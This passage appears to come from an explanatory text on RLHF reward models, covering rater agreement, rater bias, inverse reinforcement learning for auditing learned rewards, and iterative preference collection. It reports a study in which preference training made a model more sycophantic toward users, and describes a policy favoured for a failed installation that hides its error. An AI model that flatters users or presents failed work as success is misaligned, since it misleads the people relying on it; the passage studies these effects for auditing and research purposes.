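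Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If two raters agree that often, a reward model that isn't given the rater's identity can predict at most about 84% of choices. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the groups used for training and 69.6% of choices by contractors in a held-out group. The small difference is encouraging, but all the groups came from the same carefully selected team. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

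Random carelessness does less damage than a lapse that raters share. If the commuter answers a fifth of all questions by tossing a coin, the preference for A over B falls from 78% to 72% and the inferred gap from 1.25 to 0.96, but the order stays the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* traces how a systematic shift in the raters' state can enter the reward model, after which training amplifies it exponentially, like any other error in the score. If tired raters favour short answers, collecting more comparisons from them gives the model stronger evidence for the wrong preference.

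Raters may also choose strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgements when they believed a system would learn from them, and sometimes went against their own view to teach it a norm. Such choices may be good teaching, but the Bradley–Terry formula treats them as ordinary preferences.

Replacing human judges with a rule or another model changes the source of the errors. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined OLMo 3, an open model whose DPO stage used 125,000 pairs labelled by a simple heuristic, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version was more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users, and later training with verifiers didn't undo the change. With the same algorithm, training only on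 the heuristic's pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on GPT-4.1's.

### Reading the reward back from a trained model

If RLHF trains a model to pursue a reward, inverse reinforcement learning might recover that reward from the model's answers, which would let an auditor check what the model had learned. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew in advance which reward the method should recover. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained model's non-toxic outputs above toxic outputs from the same model before training.

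The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also used them to retrain the original models. The table shows how often the retrained models produced toxic text.

| Model | Before RLHF | After RLHF | After training on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
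| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the original. The larger model is a weak test, though, because RLHF had barely changed its behaviour. The researchers also sorted the outputs by toxicity before the learner saw them, which made the task much easier. An auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned wouldn't know how to sort its outputs.

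The ambiguity appeared here too. Among 60 rewards from successive rounds of training on the smaller model, eight classified similarly well but assigned different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. It is a drawback for an auditor, because the eight rewards could differ in how much lost helpfulness a small reduction in toxicity would justify, and the model's answers don't show which is right.

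A more specific behavioural model can narrow the possibilities. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked language models what someone would say in situations such as being served a friend's bad cake. They fitted the answers with a psychological model of polite speech, in which a Boltzmann-rational speaker weighs being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They also followed eight training runs, which combined two base models, two sets of feedback, and either DPO or PPO.

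The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of base model and its pretraining data seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback or the algorithm did. An auditor therefore can't assume that values inferred from a trained model came from its raters. The three weights are also only as meaningful as the psychological model the researchers had to assume.

### Does the reward have to be true?

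A developer can reply that RLHF's reward model only has to push the policy in a useful direction, and that RLHF was never meant to discover what people value. Skalse and Abate likewise accept that a reward inferred to imitate a person doesn't have to match that person's real preferences.

InstructGPT supports this defence. Its reward model mispredicted more than a quarter of choices, yet training against it produced answers that people clearly preferred. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred them at about the same rate. Much of the ambiguity is also harmless, because the best policy stays the same when a constant is added to all the scores for a prompt or when the score is divided differently among tokens.

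Unlike learning from a fixed set of demonstrations, RLHF can also correct the policy's mistakes as they appear. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and repeat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as normal in production, where developers keep updating the preference data and reward models. If a policy learns to apologise too often because apologies score highly, raters soon see the excess and mark it down. Like DAgger, the procedure collects data from the situations that the learner's own behaviour produces.

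This works well for answers that raters haven't judged, but only partly fixes the problem of answers they have misjudged. A rater who sees only the log will keep preferring the failed installation that shows no error message, and each new round of comparisons will reinforce that preference until someone tries to run the program.
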